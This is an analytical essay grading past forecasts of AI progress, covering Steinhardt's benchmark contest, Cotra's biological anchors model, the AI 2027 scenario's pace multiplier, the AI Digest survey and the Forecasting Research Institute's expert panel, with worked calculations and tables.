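Forecasters had no real trend to extrapolate on MATH in 2021. One reader of Steinhardt's results recalled that the only available scores came from GPT-3 and from GPT-2 with extra training, and that nobody had yet reported results from telling a model to reason step by step. The reader pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. He picked this example after the fact, but a low first score on a new benchmark is clearly a poor guide to the next one, so forecasters should use a very wide range. The lack of a trend is a weaker explanation for the low MMLU forecast in 2022, when Hypermind's median was below what Steinhardt thought existing methods could already achieve.

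Another possible cause is a habit of predicting little change, which is often right for the political questions that many forecasters practise on. Consistent with this, the superforecasters gave all four AI outcomes less probability than the experts did. But the habit doesn't explain why they also expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, or why the Metaculus community expected more AI developments by 2021 than happened. It may have made superforecasters slower to revise their views about AI, but it can't be the main reason for the misses.

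The results fit better with a few unexpected advances in language models that each raised several scores. In Steinhardt's contest, the two results outside the intervals were on language benchmarks, and the results on the two image and video benchmarks fell inside. In 2023 GPT-4 set the record on MMLU, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training set the record on MATH.

Epoch AI's formula for converting scores into capability helps distinguish a sudden jump from steady fast progress. By that formula, the 2021 forecasts for MATH implied fairly steady gains of about 0.7 units in the first year and 0.6 in the second. The actual gains were 2.6 units in the first year, when Minerva was released, and 0.8 in the second. Progress was therefore almost four times as fast as expected in the first year but only about 1.4 times as fast in the second. Most of the error on MATH came from one advance that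 the forecasters didn't foresee, and much less came from misjudging the usual pace.

Language models kept surprising people on MMLU in the second year, so one jump can't explain all of the surprise. Prieto expected forecasters to have learned from this and to make bolder benchmark forecasts in future, and said he had become bolder himself. Later one-year forecasts were much closer, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes.

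## Two detailed forecasts graded part by part: biological anchors and AI 2027

Steinhardt published both his MATH forecast and the list of improvements behind it, so readers could see which items he got right. We can check two much larger forecasts the same way. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used a few inputs, such as the price of computing power, to calculate when AI would transform the economy. AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might advance to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Both end dates are still in the future, but we can already compare many of their parts with what happened.

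### How the biological anchors model works

Cotra presented the model in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). It forecasts transformative AI, which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview, as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* breaks the calculation into steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does.
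2. Estimate how much computation it would take, with current methods, to train a neural network that does as much.
3. Lower that figure each year as researchers find more efficient algorithms.
4. Find the year when somebody can afford the rest, given cheaper hardware, a growing economy and the share of it that goes to AI.

The second step is the most speculative, so Cotra averaged several guesses, which she called anchors. For some, she assumed that AI must learn from tasks lasting seconds, hours or years. Another is the total computation that animal brains did over evolution. According to Epoch AI's guide to the model, she spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

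The other steps come down to one multiplication:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

Suppose transformative AI takes 10^12 times as much effective compute as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, it will reach that level in 12 / log₁₀(3.6), or about 21.6 years, around 2042. If it grows by a factor of 10.7 each year, it will take about 11.7 years, until around 2032. Cotra's median date was later, in the early 2050s, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.

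### One input wrong by a factor of 65

The two growth rates in this example come from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective that Scott Alexander wrote in February 2026. He compared the inputs with estimates by Epoch AI, which John Crox had collected in 2025 to check a later version of the model:

| Input | What Cotra expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI | Rapid growth | Close to her forecast |
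| Computation per dollar | Steady growth | Close to her forecast |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Runs became longer |
| Efficiency of algorithms | Up 30% a year | Up 200% a year |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times as much each year | 10.7 times as much each year |

The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Over five years, a yearly gain of 30% multiplies efficiency by 1.3^5 ≈ 3.7, and a yearly gain of 200% multiplies it by 3^5 = 243, about 65 times as much.

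Cotra had taken her figure mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The amount had halved about every 16 months, which is a gain of 68% a year. Cotra then lowered this to about 30%. This table shows how much each choice matters:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
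|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, Cotra's figure | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 68%, from the AlexNet study | 1.7 | 4.8 | 13.5 |
| 200%, Epoch AI's later estimate | 3 | 27 | 243 |

Her adjustment accounts for a factor of about 3.6, and the study for the other factor of 18. So her estimate would still have been far too low if she had used the study's result unchanged. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already found the obvious improvements.

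The 200% is also an estimate, though it fits Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, which puts the yearly fall in development costs from better methods and data at a factor of three. The effects of good algorithms and large budgets are hard to separate when the same companies have both. Estimates from published models can be too low if developers with better algorithms also tend to use more computing power, and too high if they tend to use less. The growth in effective compute that forecasters expected is uncertain as well. Alexander's figure is 3.6 times a year, but Crox put it at about 2.5 in the later version of the model, which would make the miss larger.

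### Would fixing one number have fixed the forecast?

Alexander thinks that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. In the simplified example above, this correction moves the date from 2042 to 2033, which is most of the total change.

Alexander's other evidence is weaker. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), the economist Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model so that spending and research speed up as AI gets more useful. Alexander reports that this version gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone only moved Crox's date from about 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also had to assume that the AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the computation needed for full automation by a factor of 5,000. He called this assumption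 the more debatable of his two changes.

That second change concerns how much computation transformative AI would take, which is Cotra's most speculative input and can't be checked until transformative AI arrives. Alexander says the anchors fit how far AI seems to have come and how far it seems to have left to go, but this is an impression rather than a test. We can score Cotra's inputs on spending, hardware and algorithms.

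### Cotra's caveats and her critics

Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. She lowered the estimate because researchers could work directly on improving results on AlexNet's benchmark, but couldn't do that for a transformative model that didn't exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to choose a different number.

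In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. According to a reader who quoted the post in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, she attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

Two critics came close to finding the error in advance. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the complicated model depended on one or two rough guesses. He mainly criticized the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, but he mentioned in passing how little work had gone into estimating algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety lab Apollo Research, expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that she had entered several inputs as single numbers instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance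 to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. A range for algorithmic progress that included 200% a year would have given those dates more weight.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he thought researchers would find a new approach to AI before the 2050s if the current one was going to take that long. Alexander credits him with the right conclusion, though so far the current approach has produced results sooner than Cotra expected instead of being replaced.

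*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* takes Yudkowsky's side and explains when multiplying rough guesses works. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.6. They don't cancel this way if one guess is wrong by much more than the others, as one of Cotra's was. The article also objects to the evolution anchor because nematodes, which are tiny worms, account for over 90% of its computation. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the date, which is a good defence of the date but doesn't justify the method that produced the anchors.

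They also disagree about whether AI has had the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted. Since 2024, developers have got much better results by letting models compute for longer before they answer. The article counts this as such a shift because Cotra's model tracks only training computation. Alexander considers the change too small to matter on a scale of twelve powers of ten. Nobody in this exchange measured how much of the error this change explains.

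A reader of Astral Codex Ten wondered whether social pressure had shaped Cotra's forecast. If she had started with a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander thought this unlikely, since the AlexNet study was almost the only one available and most of her other inputs turned out well. The reader pointed out that her 2022 update had changed about five other things, so she did have room to adjust. Outsiders can't settle this, but because Cotra published her inputs, critics could argue about particular numbers as well as her motives.

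### AI 2027 and the pace multiplier

AI 2027 has many more parts to check, from benchmark scores and company revenue to espionage and politics. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which automates its own programming at the start of 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) grades the scenario using a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed of progress in the scenario.

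For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, reaching that value in October, so the pace multiplier is 2/6, or about 0.33.

For a test score, we can compare gains by a fixed date instead. AI 2027 predicted that the record on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or a multiplier of about 0.19. (The prediction was slightly above the 84% or so that the benchmark's fair tasks allow, but the record was still well short of that limit.)

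The choice of scale can change the result. Suppose a quantity is forecast to grow from 10 to 40 in a year but only reaches 20. It has made 10 of the expected 30 units of progress, which gives 0.33. It has also made one of the two expected doublings, which gives 0.5. Doublings are the better measure for anything that grows exponentially, such as revenue or computing power.

### Why the grade could be 65%, 75% or 84%

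In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 had forecast. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion for OpenAI against a forecast of $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on schedule, while benchmark scores, company value and the speed-up of AI research were behind.

The 65% is an average over categories. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so they have a lot of influence when every prediction counts equally. If those seven were exactly on schedule and the other eight, two in each of four categories, were at half speed, the average over predictions would be (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15, or 73%. The average over the five categories would be (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%.

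AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because what AI can do with a given amount of computing power is less certain than how much computing power there will be. This is a sensible reason, since seven predictions about one input shouldn't outweigh everything else. The lower figure also made the scenario look worse, so the choice doesn't look self-serving.

The estimate for METR's time horizon also depends on the comparison used. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace expected from a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace expected from the forecasters' original graph line, which contained an error.

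The speed-up from AI assistance is even harder to grade, because the forecasters later revised their estimate of its starting value. Suppose they first thought that AI made research 1.3 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 1.5 times as fast by the end of the year. They later revise these figures to 1.1 and 1.3. The end-of-year figure only matches the original starting point, which gives a multiplier of 0, but the gain of 0.2 is exactly what they predicted, which gives a multiplier of 1. AI Futures Project's actual estimates for the end of 2025 were similar to its original estimates for the start of the scenario, and it graded this as behind schedule.

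The underlying data are poor too. A controlled trial by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slower. In Anthropic's surveys, staff estimated that AI made them 1.25 times as fast at coding in September 2025 and 4 times as fast in April 2026. But the first figure is a median among the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from another survey, so they aren't strictly comparable. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

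In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used about 75% in its calculations. The new estimate left out predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been very slow. The rise from 65% to 75% is therefore only weak evidence that AI had caught up with the scenario.

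Some of AI 2027's other predictions did well and some badly:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI agents in 2025 are impressive but unreliable, and few people use them as personal assistants | Broadly right |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0–2 months |
| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months on Epoch's index |
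| China brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 and gives priority to computing power | No sign of this |
| The public pays much more attention to AI | No increase in the chosen survey, the worst miss in August |

A commenter on *SorenJ's Shortform* thought the AI 2027 scenario had so far reached only the part that was easy to predict. This has some merit. AI Futures Project itself says that its description of companies writing rules for their models' behaviour was already true when it published. The boldest claims are about 2027, when AI is supposed to speed up its own development dramatically.

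### The most likely course is not the median

AI 2027 describes roughly what its authors thought was the most likely course of events. People often read it as their median forecast, which was later. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, because the milestone could arrive much later than 2027 but not much earlier.

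In the model run behind the AI 2027 scenario, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave a median of 2030 for this milestone, which would require progress to average only 34–40% of the scenario's pace. The grade of 65% means that progress was too slow for the scenario but faster than Lifland's median implied. Treating the scenario as his median would make him look too optimistic, when the evidence so far suggests his median was too late.

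### How the forecasters turned the grade into dates

If progress continues at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace, we can divide the number of months from publication to any event by the multiplier. Coding automation comes 21 months after April 2025 in the scenario and superintelligence 33 months after:

| Pace multiplier | Coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
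| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 0.60 | March 2028 | November 2029 |

AI Futures Project got nearly the same dates, late 2027 to mid-2029, for progress at 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. It then moved them to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

In August, the forecasters had three other ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. They define this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it. One method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that they were twice as fast with AI as without it, a gain of 1. He expected this gain to double every five months until programmers were 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which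 last 21 months and give a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would take about 15 months, giving a date in late 2027.

His three methods gave similar dates, all close to those from the pace multiplier. He took this agreement as some reason for confidence. But the same person chose the inputs for all of them, and Lifland and colleagues admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed their existing views.

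The three forecasters still disagreed a lot about when an automated coder would arrive, as the percentiles in Lifland and colleagues' forecast show:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

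A pace multiplier can't settle this, because much of the disagreement is about unknown obstacles that may appear later. Lifland, for example, worried about shortages of training data and mistakes in the model. Such concerns had led him to set his original median later than the old model's result of December 2028, and in August he still thought that had been right.

The group's forecast dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median had moved to November 2027.

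### The November 2026 update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their largest forecast change of the year on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development much. They define a superhuman AI researcher as an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

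Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic's internal capabilities index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since. METR estimates that the new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

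METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. With progress only 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of the range METR considers plausible, the same calculation would give 1.24.

They calculate that 1.7 is five months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario's figure for the end of 2026 is higher, at 1.9, but it measures how much AI speeds up software research, which is only part of AI progress because computing power also matters. According to Epoch AI's figures in the biological anchors retrospective, algorithms contribute a factor of 3 a year and computing power a factor of 3.6, so algorithms account for about 46% of progress on a logarithmic scale. Making that part 1.9 times as fast makes overall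 progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

By November, 19 months after April 2025, AI's contribution to its own development had reached the level that the scenario reaches after 24 months. That is a pace multiplier of about 1.26, compared with the overall 0.75 in August. The two figures are compatible because the August grade averages many measures, while the November one covers only this contribution. The contribution matters much more than a company's market value for forecasting what happens in 2027.

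But it is also one of the hardest things to measure. METR presented the 80% as a guess, and the public version of its report leaves out the evidence it used to rule out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Lifland and colleagues wrote their update quickly and warned that it might contain errors. They tried several methods, most of which predicted that the superhuman researcher would arrive between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on reports by Anthropic's staff, so the results aren't independent confirmations.

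If METR is right, the August model had failed badly within three months. Even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November. A forecast of 4% gets a Brier score of 0.92 when the event happens. Lifland and colleagues reported this failure themselves and looked for its cause, but reached no firm conclusion.

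### When forecasters grade themselves

All the grades for AI 2027 come from the people who wrote it. Kurzweil gave himself 86%, about twice what Armstrong's volunteers gave him, which is a good reason to be wary of self-grading. The AI 2027 forecasters have an interest in looking accurate and in persuading people that AI is moving fast. But they chose the less flattering average in February, published a spreadsheet of their grades and reported their own errors.

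Readers could therefore dispute individual grades. One asked how the graders could confirm the size of the leading company's advantage without naming the company. He also gave only a B or B− to the prediction that developers would update models "frequently", because it didn't specify how often. He had expected daily or weekly retraining.

The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, has a longer record of grading itself. It makes about ten predictions each year and grades them in the next edition, with a reason for each verdict. Of 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48% if only full hits count, 57% with half credit for the partly right predictions, and 67% with full credit for them.

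The predictions from the latest year, 2025, produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the success rate is 20%, 45% or 70% depending on whether each partial hit counts as zero, half or one. A pace multiplier handles partial hits better because it measures how far off a prediction was, but it works only for quantities. We can't use it to grade predictions that were right about a trend but named the wrong company, which was one of the report's common mistakes.

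Forecasts can also get the timing wrong. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The report graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A long record that includes such misses can show a tendency to expect things too soon, as long as nobody later regrades them as hits.

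The predictions don't come with probabilities, and the forecasters say they prefer to predict unlikely events, for which 48% could be an excellent result. With half credit, they scored 75% on companies' products and behaviour and 38% each on investment and geopolitics, though the last two topics contain only four predictions each. The table of topics covers only 57 of the 59 predictions it is meant to include. Anyone can find this small mistake because the report publishes its counts.

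## Forecasts for the end of 2025 and 2026

In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Their benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those in Steinhardt's contest. In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute assembled a more eminent panel of experts, and AI has already beaten some of the scores the panel expected for 2030.

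### The AI Digest survey

The 421 respondents were volunteers, most of whom had heard about the survey on X or in the AI Digest's newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

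They forecast the best score on five benchmarks related to AI research. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, which raised some of the starting scores:

| Benchmark | Start | After o3 | Median forecast | Result | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |
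| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench is the level of human experts. The pace multiplier is the actual gain since o3 divided by the forecast gain, with percentages first converted to capability using the logistic formula behind Epoch's index. Progress was faster than forecast on some benchmarks and slower on others, so the group had no strong bias in either direction.

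For each benchmark, between 127 and 149 people also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it. This looks like excellent calibration, but there were only five results, and everyone was forecasting the same ones.

The median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, partly by luck. The 138 people on the leaderboard who answered before o3 had a median about 30 percentage points too low, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that o3 had already beaten it by the end of 2024. The 275 who answered after o3 were about 10 points too high. The 24% score for o3 came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI, which decided the result, measured o3 at about 18.7%.

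### Why respondents missed

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Some expected the tasks to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Many also thought developers would avoid publishing scores that suggested their models could carry out serious cyberattacks, but developers did publish high scores.

On SWE-bench Verified, respondents sensibly argued that the tasks suited reasoning models, that developers worked specifically on this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range. But their median forecast was 88%, and all the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved only 87% of the tasks. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had limited the record to about 80%. OpenAI later found faults in at least 16% of the tasks, which makes that explanation more likely, so respondents may have judged the models' abilities more accurately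 than their forecast error suggests.

Models can do many OSWorld tasks without images of the screen, but respondents who expected little progress thought the benchmark required models to understand such images. The result is also hard to compare with the starting score because the benchmark's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its own models:

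| Risk | Change | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The three settled forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The weapons forecast accounts for most of the error. A model could receive the high rating either by helping experts invent a new kind of threat or by giving substantial help to people with basic training. Many respondents argued, apparently correctly, that models wouldn't do the first, but they underestimated how much models would help people with basic training.

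Respondents' largest error was on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (a recent month's revenue times twelve) was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the result. One cause was an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. Applying that growth to the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI later estimated for the end of 2024 would have given a forecast of about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold from the $6.4 billion estimate.

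But respondents overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. About 0.4% of Americans had named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and the median respondent expected 2% by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%. Some of the respondents with the highest forecasts had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to get far more attention.

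Being right about benchmark scores is only weak evidence of being right about HLMI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests a naive reading of these results, in which the world may be on track for the group's median HLMI date of 2030 because the group was about right on benchmarks. It also reports that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better than people who expected it later. Epoch AI found that those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. Someone can expect both high benchmark scores and a late HLMI date because they think benchmarks leave out much of what matters.

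### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute chose its forecasters much more deliberately. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. They include highly cited professors, staff of the leading AI companies and 12 people from *TIME*'s lists of the most influential people in AI. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

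The panel gets five or six questions about once a month. Each comes with background information, past figures where they exist, and resolution criteria. For quantities, forecasters usually give a median and a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the answer. Experts who take part in every survey receive $2,000 a year, and there are prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. In the first three surveys, the typical expert spent 44 minutes per survey and the typical superforecaster spent 90.

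People with links to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 28% of the experts who responded but 14% of those invited. Staff of top AI labs made up 8% of those who responded but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, and the results hardly changed.

AI has overtaken the experts' forecasts on two benchmarks and nearly reached their forecast for METR's 80% time horizon:

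| Measure | Experts answered | Experts' median | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% by about the time the survey closed |
| 80% time horizon | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

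The best FrontierMath score was 19% when Murphy and colleagues wrote the question. The experts expected 75% by the end of 2030 and the public expected 50%. About 23% of the experts gave a median of 90% or more. AI passed 75% within about 15 months, although the experts had expected this to take more than five years. That is a pace multiplier of more than 4, similar to the first-year result on MATH in Steinhardt's contest.

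LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, the experts' median forecast for 2030, and said that the experts were substantially underestimating progress. One reader replied that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous best models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems.

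The reader has a point about the size of the jump. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. The forecast is for the best score by any model, so luck tends to push the result up. But forecasters should have allowed for luck. The experts' median of 14% for the whole of 2026 amounts to about two of the 15 problems, fewer than existing models could already solve between them.

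The time horizon forecasts were the least excusable, because the panel had a well-known trend to work from. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

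Extending METR's trends from the day the survey opened gives:

| Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days (the trend since 2019) | 3.7 hours |
| 129 days (the trend since 2023) | 5.9 hours |

All three groups were slightly below even the slower trend. These doubling times are for 50% horizons, but they are still the obvious baseline.

Experts didn't change their long-run views much after these surprises. Between the first survey and the one in spring 2026, their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

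### A vote share reported as a probability

One question in the first survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people in most domains. The first version of Murphy and colleagues' paper reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance of being the closest match to reality. The paper contrasted this with company leaders' much bolder claims.

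But the question was what *percentage of the panel* would choose each scenario in 2030, so the experts were forecasting a vote. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 15% if it isn't. Her best estimate of the vote share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 22%, more than twice the probability she gives to rapid progress.

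Readers pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected the paper within weeks. The paper now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The organisers had a good reason to ask about a vote, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true but can still count the votes. They also noted that this was one of many questions and didn't affect their main findings.

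The correction doesn't show how respondents interpreted the question. At least one superforecaster said he had read it as asking for a probability, and others probably did too. The 23% therefore probably mixes expected votes with probabilities, so it isn't directly comparable with a company leader's prediction. Asking separately for the probability of each scenario would have avoided the problem, even if the answers couldn't be scored.

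### Who was closest?

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts by several groups with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

He included his own forecasts, some of which he made as a panel member. He had expected an 80% time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026, which is what the faster trend implies. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, well above most of the panel's forecasts. By his account, AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He also says he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but the panel's question was about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so he may have the date wrong. If he meant 2025, his forecast was about 9 points too low.

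The groups also underestimated how much people would use AI and how much revenue AI companies would earn. Most forecasters expected people to use AI in 4% of work by the end of 2025, but they used it in 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027's revenue forecast was too low, at $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

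Todd's evidence for ranking experts above superforecasters is weak. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed, and the superforecasters' median for the time horizon was slightly higher than the experts'. Todd also compares mainly software benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, so the finding that people underestimated AI doesn't apply to every measure.

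Todd blames his low forecasts on two mistakes. In early 2025 he wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also treated gains in benchmark scores as linear, when a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. This matches the logistic formula, in which those two rises equal 0.7 and 0.8 units of capability, while a rise from 10% to 12% equals only 0.2.

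The first mistake seems to have mattered more, at least on FrontierMath. The best score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40.7% at the end of the year. Adding the same number of points over the next eight or nine months would give 62%, and adding the same gain in capability would give 67%, but the actual score was 94%. A forecaster who read the scale correctly would still have predicted far too low a score, because progress on this benchmark was nearly three times as fast in 2026 as in 2025.

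### Company leaders

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, readers should expect it in six to 18 months. This range fits his comparison, but he chose it after seeing the results, and it allows a pace multiplier from 0.33 to 1.

Several of their best-known predictions did not come true by the stated date. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) notes that this hadn't happened by September. AI Forecast Ledger also counts it as a miss, along with Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and OpenAI's Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

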